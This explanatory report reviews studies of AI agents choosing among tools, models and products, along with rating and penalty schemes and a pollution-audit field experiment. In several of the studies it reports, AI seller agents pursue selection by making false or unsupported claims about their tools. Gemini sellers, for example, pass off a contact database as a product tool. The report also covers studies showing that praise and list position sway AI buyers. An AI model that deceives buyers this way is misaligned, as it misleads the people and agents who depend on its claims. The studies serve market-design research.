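Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI applications to other software. A program that offers tools this way is an MCP server. The official registry listed 24,135 servers on 22 August 2026, up 46% in 39 days. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 of the servers that run on the user's own computer and tried to connect to each one once. Of these, 48.8% completed the connection, 13.3% needed login details that Afsar didn't supply, and nearly all the rest failed to start.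 Some servers might have worked on a second try, so the true share of working servers is probably a little higher.

A tool's listing describes how to call it but not how well it works. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, looked at three common listing formats, including MCP's. None has a field for how often the tool succeeds, what evidence supports that figure or when the evidence expires. A reliable tool and a poor one can therefore have the same listing, and Mittal argues that this drives out vendors who spend money on reliability. The argument is theoretical and includes no new measurements.

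Some descriptions are also wrong. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an AI-based checker to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code, and the checker flagged 9.93% as mismatched. Most commonly, the description overstated what the code could do. A mismatch can be accidental, since a developer may change the code and forget to update the description.

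### Ten tools compete for the same questions

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind, tested what happens when AI agents write the listings. They took ten popular Amazon data tools and ten for Instagram from the Apify store, where developers sell programs that collect data from websites. The Amazon tools looked like rivals but did quite different things. Two collected full product details, for example, while another was a database of sellers' contact details.

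For each platform, the researchers wrote 360 questions, asking for 12 pieces of information about each of 30 products or accounts. One question might ask for a product's bestseller rank, another for an account's number of followers. Before the market opened, they ran every tool on every product or account and used fixed rules to record which questions each tool could answer. They could then tell, without an AI judge, whether a buyer's choice would have worked.

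Each market ran for 20 rounds. In every round, a buyer agent received each question in a new session, with the ten descriptions in random order. It saw no prices, vendor names or ratings, and could choose only one tool. The buyers were Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI.

The first round used the vendors' own descriptions. Before each later round, a seller agent for each tool could rewrite its description in up to 300 characters. The seller saw one real output record from its tool, all the current descriptions and how often buyers had picked each tool. Its instructions set the goal of being selected more often and included nothing about honesty or exaggeration. Five models played the sellers in separate markets, with one market per model for each combination of the two platforms and two buyers, making 20 in total.

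### Separating dishonest claims from inaccurate ones

A seller can publish a false claim because it ignored its evidence or because its evidence was misleading. Tang and colleagues separate the two with two counts:

- An unsupported claim promises a field that is missing from the output record the seller saw. This count measures honesty.
- An overclaimed field is one that the tool returns for fewer than half of the 30 products or accounts. This count measures accuracy.

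Suppose the record includes a bestseller rank, but the tool returns a rank for only eight of the 30 products. A seller that advertises the rank has made an honest mistake, and its claim counts as overclaimed but not unsupported. If the seller also advertises a sales estimate that the record doesn't contain, that claim is unsupported, even if the tool returns estimates for most other products.

The honesty count is a little harsh. One record is a small sample, and a seller might reasonably expect other records to contain more fields. Two tools never returned a usable record, so every field their sellers named counted as unsupported. But these problems affected all five seller models equally, so they can't explain large differences between the models.

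An AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, marked which of the 12 fields each description promised. Gemini was also one of the five sellers, so some of the text it judged was its own. A second judge, Claude Opus 5, agreed with 97% of Gemini's decisions on a random sample of Amazon descriptions and 99% on Instagram (kappas of 0.92 and 0.98). Spotting whether a short text names a field is much easier than judging an essay's quality.

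### How inflated claims affected buyers and sellers

All five seller models added claims that their tools couldn't meet, which Tang and colleagues call toolflation. The vendors' Amazon descriptions had an average of 0.4 overclaimed fields each. By the last five rounds, the average was between 0.9 and 1.6 for four of the models and 5.6 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The table gives the share of questions for which the buyer chose a tool that could answer, averaged over the last five rounds.

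| Who wrote the descriptions | Amazon, Claude Code | Amazon, Codex | Instagram, Claude Code | Instagram, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors (first round) | 87–88% | 89% | 74% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 91% | 92% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 83% | 89% | 92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 94% | 89% | 93% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90% | 87% | 75% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31% | 29% | 40% | 40% |

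When the first four models were the sellers, buyers did about as well as before and often better. These sellers exaggerated somewhat, but they also listed specific fields, which helped buyers choose among the tools that worked.

The Gemini sellers copied the most successful listings. By the end, about half of the fields the sellers promised were missing from the records they had seen, and the ten descriptions were worded much the same. Buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and chose the first one listed in 61% to 79% of cases. The order was random, so this was close to choosing a tool at random, which would have succeeded 28% of the time on Amazon.

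The seller-contact database shows why exaggeration spread. It could answer none of the 360 questions. In the market with Gemini sellers and Claude Code as the buyer, its seller at first described it more or less accurately, and no buyer chose it. Once the seller presented it as a product tool, buyers chose it up to 53 times per round. The seller twice went back to describing it as a contact database, and both times buyers stopped choosing it.

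A vendor that improves its product can still lose most of its customers, even when buyers are no worse off. With DeepSeek sellers on Amazon, the best tool's share of choices fell from about 63% to 21%, while buyers' success stayed at 87% to 90% because they chose other capable tools.

In a shorter rerun on Amazon, Tang and colleagues added a sentence telling the Gemini sellers to describe only what their tools returned. Buyers succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 41% over the same rounds without the sentence. A version that stressed the seller's dependence on revenue lowered the success rate to 30%. The honesty sentence is easy to add, but each vendor writes its own seller's instructions, and the contact database's owner would have lost every customer by adding it.

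The collapse occurred with one version of one model, and all ten sellers in a market used the same model. Real markets mix models and give buyers other information. In *Actor Quality is here* (2025), for example, Apify announced automated quality scores for all its public tools. According to Apify's *Actor quality score* page, the reliability part of the score depends on how often a tool's runs succeed and whether it passes automated tests. That should expose a broken tool, but not a working tool that is wrong for the task, such as a contact database when the buyer needs a product's price.

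### Praise, list position and numerical limits

A description can mislead an agent without making a false claim. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and mini, pairs of tool listings that differed in one respect. Adding four kinds of praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", raised the share of trials in which the model chose that tool by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. Adding a checkable fact, such as a forecast's resolution, raised it by 28 and 40 points.

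Neither model ever chose a praised tool that didn't cover the region or language the user needed. But when a tool's numerical limit was too small for the job, praise raised nano's share of wrong choices from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. Nano did worst when the units differed. Asked to handle a 300-megabyte file with either a tool that accepted only 5 megabytes or one that accepted 2 gigabytes, it chose the 5-megabyte tool in 80% of trials when that tool was praised and in half of trials when it wasn't.

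When the two listings were identical, both models chose the first one about 86% of the time. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually chose the second. This fits the behaviour of the Toolflation buyers, which relied on list position when the descriptions no longer helped them choose.

Wang also explains why vendors keep praising their tools. For nano, the praise multiplied the odds of selection by about 23. Two equal tools without praise would each get half the choices. If one vendor adds praise, its share rises to 23 / (23 + 1) = 96%. If the other vendor does the same, each is back to half, and both have spent effort on text that gives the buyer no useful information. Neither has reason to stop alone, because its share would fall to about 4%.

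A registry can change this by showing limits as separate fields and hiding the sales text from the agent. With both changes, nano's correct choices on numerical limits rose from 49% to 88%. It had scored 84% with ordinary prose that contained no praise, so the changes helped mainly by weakening the effect of praise. Labels and warnings were less dependable. In the exploratory tests, a "Sponsored" label reduced choices of the promoted tool by 26 to 34 points in four of five models, but a warning to the agent affected only one.

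The main experiments cover two small models choosing between two tools. The results are provisional until independent raters confirm that the praise contains no factual claims. Wang split the results by type of limit after seeing the data, so the figures for each type deserve more caution than the overall effect of praise. The separate fields help only if someone checks that their contents are true.

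### What a perfect rating would be worth

The Toolflation records can be used to measure the value of a rating. Tang and colleagues know which tool can answer each question, so they can calculate how well a buyer would do with perfect information.

| How the buyer chooses | Amazon | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 28% | 35% |
| From the vendors' descriptions | 87–89% | 74–80% |
| From the Gemini sellers' descriptions | 29–31% | 40% |
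| Always the best single tool | 92% | about 71–79% |
| The best tool for each question | 98% | 94% |

The success rate for the best Instagram tool is an estimate. In one market, buyers sent 96% of the questions to that tool and succeeded on 75% of all questions. The tool's own success rate across all the questions would be between about 71% and 79%, depending on how buyers did on the other 4% and whether the tool could have answered them.

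A simple ranking is nearly enough for choosing among the Amazon tools. A buyer that always uses the top-ranked tool gains 64 points over choosing at random, and matching each question to the right tool adds only six more. For the Instagram tools, using the top-ranked one adds 36 to 44 points, and matching adds another 15 to 23. One Amazon tool does almost everything, while the Instagram tools specialise more, with some collecting profiles and others posts.

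A ranking can harm buyers when descriptions are informative. In five of the ten Instagram markets, buyers reached 89% to 93% by choosing from descriptions alone. Always using the top-ranked tool would have given them 79% at best. A rating site for such a market should publish results for each kind of question as well as an overall score.

The value of a rating also depends on what buyers already know. Always using the best tool would have added only three to five points with the vendors' own Amazon descriptions, but about 62 points with the Gemini sellers' descriptions. An independent rating is therefore worth little while sellers are fairly honest and a great deal once they aren't.

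Even a crude rating would help in the worst case. Four of the ten Amazon tools answered none of the questions. A buyer that excluded those four and chose at random among the other six would succeed about 47% of the time (0.28 × 10 / 6), compared with 28% when choosing at random among all ten.

The 98% and 94% figures are upper limits, because they assume the buyer knows which tool will work for each product or account. A real rating would more likely predict success by type of question. The calculation also gives every question equal weight and every tool the same price, but a company that needs only product prices might do just as well with a cheaper tool that returns four basic fields.

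The 600 test runs cost only $8.94 in fees, or about 45 cents per tool, although the researchers wrote the inputs by hand. At that rate, tests of a similar size for all 24,135 servers in the MCP registry would cost roughly $11,000 in fees, a small amount for a company that runs a large store. The total cost would be higher, since someone has to design suitable tests for each kind of tool and repeat them when the tools change.

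Tang and colleagues suggest that a store show each vendor's description of a tool alongside the store's own records of what the tool returned. An outside evaluator could publish the same information. Mittal adds that evaluators should publish their tests in a form that others can rerun, so that buyers don't have to take the evaluator's word for the result.

### A penalty based on complaints

Some claims are much harder to test. A marketplace can't easily check whether every shirt is organic cotton or every cream has passed a clinical trial. It does see complaints, but some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, propose a penalty that uses only this noisy information:

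P = c(1 + λr) max(0, D − τ)

Here r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, which the platform shows as stars (0.8 is four stars). D is the share of buyers who complain, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. After each round, the platform subtracts the penalty P from the seller's reputation and adds a small recovery, ρ(1 − r). Sellers with lower reputations make fewer sales.

The simplest alternative is a flat penalty, P = cD, but honest sellers get complaints too. If a share p of satisfied buyers complains by mistake, an honest seller's reputation settles at about 1 − cp/ρ instead of returning to 1. Making c large enough to deter dishonest sellers also lowers honest sellers' reputations.

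The tolerance τ allows for mistaken complaints. The platform sets it to their estimated usual rate plus a margin. The term max(0, D − τ) is zero for any seller at or below the tolerance, and above it only the excess counts.

The factor (1 + λr) makes the penalty rise with reputation. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so the same deception produces fewer complaints. They set λ to about 3.6, so misled buyers complain 4.6 times as often about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. Under a flat penalty, the most reputable sellers would therefore lose the least for the same deception, even though they have the most customers to mislead.

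In this example, two sellers start with four stars. The values τ = 0.075 and λ = 3.6 are close to those in the paper. The other values are invented: c is 1, the recovery rate ρ is 0.2, 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and 26% of misled buyers complain. The dishonest seller misleads half of its buyers, so its complaint rate is 0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 15.5%.

| | Honest seller | Dishonest seller |
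|---|---|---|
| Starting reputation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Complaint rate, D | 0.050 | 0.155 |
| Excess over the tolerance | 0 | 0.080 |
| Reputation factor, 1 + 3.6 × 0.8 | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.31 |
| Recovery, 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| New reputation | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| New reputation with a flat penalty of 2D | 0.74 | 0.53 |

The dishonest seller falls from 4 stars to about 2.7, while the honest seller rises slightly. A flat penalty would need a strength of 2 to lower the dishonest seller's rating by the same amount. At that strength, it would also lower the honest seller's rating to 3.7 stars in the first round and eventually to 2.5.

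### Results in a simulated market

Yang and colleagues tested the penalty in a simulation based on the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. In each market, 30 AI sellers competed over five rounds. The simulation included every product's true attributes, but the penalty used only complaints. Honest sellers kept all their sales under the new penalty, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty, 96% under each of three older reputation rules, and 89% under the new penalty without its tolerance. The new penalty also gave the lowest combined harm to buyers and honest sellers with all four seller models.

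In all these comparisons, whenever a seller's reputation fell, the software added a note about the fall to the seller's instructions, with a direction to reverse its latest change. Without that note, the penalty barely changed what sellers wrote. With a version of the note that stayed in place after the first fall, the share of added claims that were false dropped by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that wrote the most false claims, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

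A generic note of the same length had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, because lying now lost them sales. That is possible, but the lasting note also included an instruction not to bring the change back, and the sellers may partly have been following it. A marketplace can't make vendors install such a note, though a vendor that wants its sales back has some reason to. Without the note, the penalty can still steer buyers away from dishonest sellers by lowering their reputations, but the listings stay false.

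The study also found that telling sellers to be honest didn't work. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the claims they added were still false. This seems to contradict the Toolflation rerun, but the prompts also pushed sellers strongly away from honesty, and one version told them to ignore generic disclaimers. The sellers were also older models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini. Together, the two results suggest that an honesty instruction can work when nothing else in the prompt works against it.

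### What the platform would have to know

The platform can apply the penalty without knowing which claims are true, but it does need other facts that are hard to observe. It sets τ using the sellers with the fewest complaints, which it assumes are honest. This works only if enough honest sellers remain. In a market where nearly everyone exaggerates, the estimate of τ would be too high, and the platform would leave some deception unpenalized.

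Setting λ is harder, because the platform would have to know how many misled buyers stay silent at each level of reputation. Yang and colleagues assume a figure and leave measuring it to future work. A platform could estimate it by checking a random sample of claims directly and comparing the false ones with the complaints they produced.

The factor (1 + λr) also can't fully make up for missing complaints, because the platform subtracts the tolerance before applying it. Suppose 69% of misled buyers complain about a seller with no reputation and 15% about one with a perfect reputation, which is the 4.6-fold difference that λ is meant to offset. If each seller misleads half of its buyers, the first has a complaint rate of 37% and a penalty of 0.295, while the second has a complaint rate of 10% and a penalty of 0.115.

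A careful seller could avoid the penalty by keeping its complaint rate at the level the platform tolerates. In the same example, the seller with a perfect reputation could mislead a quarter of its buyers, because its complaint rate would be 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 7.5%, the tolerated level. When Yang and colleagues told their AI sellers to exploit the tolerance, the sellers misjudged it. Between 47% and 77% of the claims they added were false, and their reputations collapsed. Newer models may judge the tolerance more accurately.

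Competitors could also file fake complaints, much as fake reviewers can distort an open registry. If a rival raised the honest four-star seller's complaint rate from 5% to 12.5%, the seller's reputation would fall from 0.80 to about 0.65 in one round instead of rising to 0.84. A seller with a higher reputation would lose more reputation from each fake complaint above the tolerance, so the platform would need to confirm that each complaint came from a real purchase.

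## From ratings to choices: model routers and AI shoppers

Software increasingly acts on ratings that no person reads. A router predicts which AI model will answer a request well enough and sends the request to that model. A shopping agent compares products for its owner and may buy one.

### How a router spends money on quality

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, built routers that choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. They used GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, which newer models have long since replaced. For each request q, the router estimates P(strong wins | q), the chance that the strong model's answer would be preferred. It then compares this estimate with a threshold, α:

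- if P ≥ α, the request goes to the strong model
- if P < α, it goes to the weak model

At a threshold of 0.7, a request with an estimate of 0.6 goes to the cheap model. Raising the threshold saves money and usually lowers quality.

The router makes its estimate before either model has answered, so the estimate depends on the router's training data. Ong and colleagues started with about 65,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, then added about 120,000 comparisons between GPT-4's answers and Mixtral's. GPT-4 itself judged these comparisons, at a total cost of around $700. If GPT-4 favoured its own answers equally on every request, the operator could compensate by raising the threshold. But if it overrated only its long explanations, for example, the router would overspend on requests for explanations, and no single threshold could correct that.

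The table shows how many requests had to go to GPT-4 to close half the quality gap between the two models.

| Test | Random routing | Best router | Cost saving | Score as a share of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (open questions, AI judge) | 49.0% | 13.4% | 3.66 times | 95% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.0% | 33.6% | 1.49 times | 87% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.1% | 35.4% | 1.41 times | 92% |

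The savings are relative to random routing, not to using GPT-4 for everything. According to the paper's abstract, the savings are over two times "without sacrificing response quality", but on the mathematics test the router scored 75 and GPT-4 scored 86. The savings fell to 2.49, 1.27 and 1.14 times when the router had to close 80% of the gap instead of half.

The largest saving came on MT-Bench, the only one of the three tests marked by an AI judge. This would be expected if the router had learned what an AI judge prefers, but Ong and colleagues suggest that the training requests resembled MT-Bench's questions more than those in the other tests. The judge's labels also carried real information, since adding them to the training data cut the best router's use of GPT-4 from 53.6% to 33.6% on the mathematics test, where answers are either right or wrong.

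### When matching beats a single choice

Suppose service A is right on 80% of legal questions and 60% of coding questions, and service B is the reverse. On an even mix, both score 70%, so ranking them by overall score doesn't help anyone choose. Sending each question to the better service gives 80%. A rater that picks the better service three times in four gives 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75%, which is still better than using either service alone.

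The same rater would give worse results to a law firm whose questions are 90% legal. Using A for everything would give the firm 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78%, and using the rater would lower that to 75%. In this example, matching helps only if the rater's accuracy is higher than the share of the customer's most common type of question.

Real routers often fail to beat the best single model. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routers using 33 models and 21 sets of tasks. Different models led in mathematics, coding and logic, so matching tasks to models could improve results. But the leading routers performed about equally well, and several others, including the commercial service OpenRouter, did no better than always using the model with the highest average score. This comparison somewhat favours the single model, because Li and colleagues picked it after seeing the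 results. A company choosing in advance might pick a worse one.

The leading routers did almost as well as sending each set of tasks to its best model. Most of their benefit therefore probably comes from telling mathematics from code, which a buyer could do with a short table of scores by subject. This fits the evidence from tool markets, where matching added most when the tools specialised.

All the routers fell well short of a perfect chooser, which would use hindsight to pick a model that answered correctly whenever there was one. On questions that at most three of 20 small models answered correctly, two of the leading routers got less than a quarter right. Li and colleagues see room for improvement on these questions, but some of the gap may be impossible to close. If 20 models guess at random and independently on a question with four options, at least one will be right 99.7% of the time,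 and no router can predict which.

### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI brought routing to a mass audience in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 as a group of models behind a router. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router chose a model based on the type and complexity of the request, the tools it needed and explicit instructions such as "think hard". It also learned from users' behaviour, and switched to smaller models once a user reached a usage limit.

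OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the previous menu of models a "very confusing mess". But *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that many users disliked losing control over the choice of model, and some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing, and it restored the older GPT-4o for paying users. One user whom Willison quotes had relied on GPT-4o for creative work and found GPT-5 worse at it, while accepting that GPT-5 was meant to be stronger at reasoning and coding. Even a router that predicts quality accurately can fail this user if it measures a kind of quality the user doesn't need.

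An operator pays for the computing, so it has a reason to prefer cheap models. But OpenAI's GPT-5 router at first increased the use of expensive ones. The share of free users who used slower "reasoning" models rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and those on its cheapest plan, and gave them the fastest and cheapest model in the new series by default. This saved money and spared people a wait of up to several minutes, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

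Paying users have since gained more control. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes a setting that turns automatic switching on or off, and GPT-6 lets users choose how much the model thinks, within their plan's limits.

### What AI shoppers respond to

A shopping agent usually sees ratings alongside prices, badges and a page layout, all of which can affect its choice. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues measured each effect separately by having AI agents buy one product from each page of a mock online shop they built. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges so they could attribute changes in the agents' choices to these features and not to product quality.

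A statistical model then gives each feature a weight, β:

new odds of being chosen = old odds × e^(β × change in the feature)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the weight on the star rating is 4.913, so an extra 0.1 stars multiplies a product's odds of selection by e^0.49, or 1.63. This raises a 10% chance of selection to 15.4%. The table shows how five changes affect a product that starts at 10%. The price and review rows are calculated from the published weights.

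| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The agents reacted strongly to small differences in ratings. With GPT-4.1 as the shopper, a seller rated 0.1 stars higher could charge 67% more without losing sales. But if individual reviews typically vary by about one star, an average of 100 reviews has a standard error of 0.1, so chance could easily produce that difference.

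Position also affected the agents' choices. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving from the second row to the first was worth about as much to a seller as being able to double its price, but for Gemini it was worth only as much as a 17% price increase. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. The "Sponsored" label reduced sales at a given position, but a seller that pays for a higher position may still gain overall.

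These models are old. A later poster by the same team (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues) covers newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 and describes effects in the same directions. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* also found that a model update can drastically change which products sell, so a seller could suddenly lose customers even if its product and rating stayed the same.

Other researchers have found similar weaknesses. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures a marketing cue's effect by the price premium it can offset, and found a strong preference for products listed first. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that attaching biasing text to inferior options could make a model pass over the best one.

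### Taking the first offer

Some agents will negotiate with sellers instead of reading a page. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated such a market at Microsoft. AI agents for up to 100 customers searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the agents of up to 300 businesses, and paid for an offer. The customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P,

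where V is the value of having the request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. V is twice the average price of the requested items. If a meal costs $12 on average, V is $24, so a suitable meal at $11 gives a gain of $13. A $9 meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer asked for gives a loss of $9.

Every model strongly favoured the first of three offers, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never taking the third. Bansal and colleagues conclude that responding quickly could matter 10 to 30 times as much as quality, but that may go too far. The three businesses were identical in their companion test of list position. If the three offers in this test were identical too, customers lost nothing when agents accepted the first one. The result would then show that agents stop looking early, but not how much worse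 an offer they would accept.

Another experiment suggests that stopping early can leave customers worse off. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrived first.

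List position had little effect on the leading models in this market, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of which had shown position bias in the mock shop. The bias therefore depends on the setting as well as the model. It may have been weaker here because agents could question a business before buying. A marketplace could stop businesses from competing to respond first by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together in random order.

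### One score or several

A single score is easy to sort by and was nearly enough for the Amazon data tools, but in the example of services A and B it leaves out the only information that matters. The LLMRouterBench results suggest that a few broad categories would provide much of the benefit of matching.

If an evaluator splits 50 tasks into five groups of ten, the standard error of the measured success rate for a service that succeeds 80% of the time rises from 5.7 percentage points overall to 12.6 in each group. An evaluator should add categories only when it can add enough tasks to score each one reliably.

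### Whether to show uncertainty

When an agent pays 67% more for an extra 0.1 stars, that difference may be within the rating's margin of error. Publishing the margin beside each score would show whether it is. However, people may find the margin confusing, and it's not clear that shopping agents would use it.

The evaluator can instead account for uncertainty by ranking services on the lower end of each one's confidence interval. Suppose one service passes 9 of 10 tests and another passes 85 of 100. The first has the higher pass rate, but the lower ends of the 95% intervals are about 60% and 77%, so the second would rank higher. This protects buyers from lucky scores, but it puts new services at a disadvantage because they have had fewer tests.

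### Minimum standards or rankings

If every service on a list has passed a suitable minimum standard, an agent that takes the first offer will do limited harm. A minimum also stops software from sending all its business to a service whose lead is due to chance. But unlike a ranking, a minimum gives sellers no reason to improve once they have passed, and a service whose true quality is exactly at the minimum will fail about half the time.

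A minimum standard suits requirements that a customer won't compromise on, such as protecting private data, and a ranking can then order the services that pass. Similarly, a buyer might use G2's scores to make a shortlist and then run a pilot.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) requires a minimum level of evidence for a purchase. A second, cheaper model reads the shopper's stated concern and the product information. If it judges the evidence insufficient, the agent must ask the shopper to confirm before it buys. This is a sensible safeguard for expensive purchases, but someone who delegated the shopping to save time may not want many of these questions.

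### Who sets the weights

Users' instructions can change how an agent chooses. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had a model choose among Amazon sellers. When asked to focus on delivery time, the model chose the faster seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. In the mock shop, telling agents to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge.

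The platform has a case for setting the weights itself, because it can see returns, complaints and signs of fraud that a shopper can't, and many people will never adjust a setting. But it may earn money from the result. The "Overall Pick" badge let sellers raise prices by 65% to 138% without losing sales, so a platform that awarded it to its most profitable sellers could cost shoppers a lot.

People can be influenced in the same way. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. People chose sponsored e-books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books had paid placement in search results. When participants could swap their book for a dollar, there was no significant evidence that those who had used this chatbot valued their books less, so it is unclear whether they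 were harmed.

The best arrangement is probably a published default that users can override, with seller payments kept out of the weights. ChatGPT's history supports having both a default and an override, since a long menu confused people and a router without a manual option angered them.

### Keeping some traffic for new services

If software always picks the top-rated service, a new one may never get enough customers to earn a reliable rating. Suppose an established service succeeds 75% of the time and a new one 80%. In a trial of ten requests, the new service has a 32% chance of succeeding on seven or fewer, which would make it look worse than the established one. If it then gets no more requests, there will be no new results to correct its rating.

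AI buyers may make this more likely, because they often choose the same few products. Latent Space surveyed the recommendations of leading models in 2026 and found one dominant first choice across all the models in 28 of 161 product categories.

A router that handles 10,000 requests a month could send 5% of them, or 500, to the newcomer, which would reduce the standard error to about 1.8 points. If the newcomer succeeds only 60% of the time, the trial causes 75 extra failures a month. If it succeeds 80% of the time, moving all requests to it adds about 500 successes a month.

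The customers in the trial bear that risk, which is acceptable for product descriptions but not for drug dosages. A poor service could also keep returning under new names to collect the reserved traffic. The router's operator can limit both problems by requiring newcomers to pass a private test first and by giving them only requests where a mistake is easy to fix.

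## Who pays the rater: auditors in Gujarat and a consumer group's plan

Software that acts on ratings will also act on biased ones, and one obvious source of bias is the rater's income. G2, for example, plans to charge the vendors it tests. A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides strong evidence of the effects such fees can have.

### Plants that chose their own auditors

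Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and send pollution readings to the state regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper one cost around $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

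Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The 240 plants in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, four things changed:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
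2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors got about $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

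The colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of control plants, which showed how much auditors underreported pollution under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of control plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

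Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new arrangement cut that to about 5%.

The treatment plants also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the control plants six months after the last audits. Most of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few very dirty control plants account for part of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

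### Why nobody can say which change did the work

Every plant in the treatment group received all four changes, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. Testing every combination would mean dividing the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few in each to give clear answers.

The parts probably also depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable even with some repeat readings. Without checks, an auditor could keep the extra money from a higher fee or pass it back to the plant as a discount. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs still has a reason to invent readings.

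Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group fell through the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect apart from the scheme's other parts. But the researchers introduced it at all of these plants at once, so something else that changed at the same time could be responsible. They can more confidently rule out the explanation that more honest audit firms joined the new scheme, because firms that worked in both groups were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at treatment plants than at control plants.

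*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which is about AI audits, cites the experiment as evidence that auditors are more accurate when a common pool pays them. This credits payment alone with the effect of the whole package of changes. The paper's recommendation is broader: a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or a central fund should pay. Other evidence supports this. For example, car owners who can pick their own emissions tester tend to pick a lenient one.

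The recommendation would be a large change from common practice. Raji and colleagues reviewed ten third-party audit schemes, mostly American, covering products from toys to financial accounts. In all six that use private auditors, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. In the other four, public inspectors carry out the audits and the regulator pays.

### What carries over to AI evaluators

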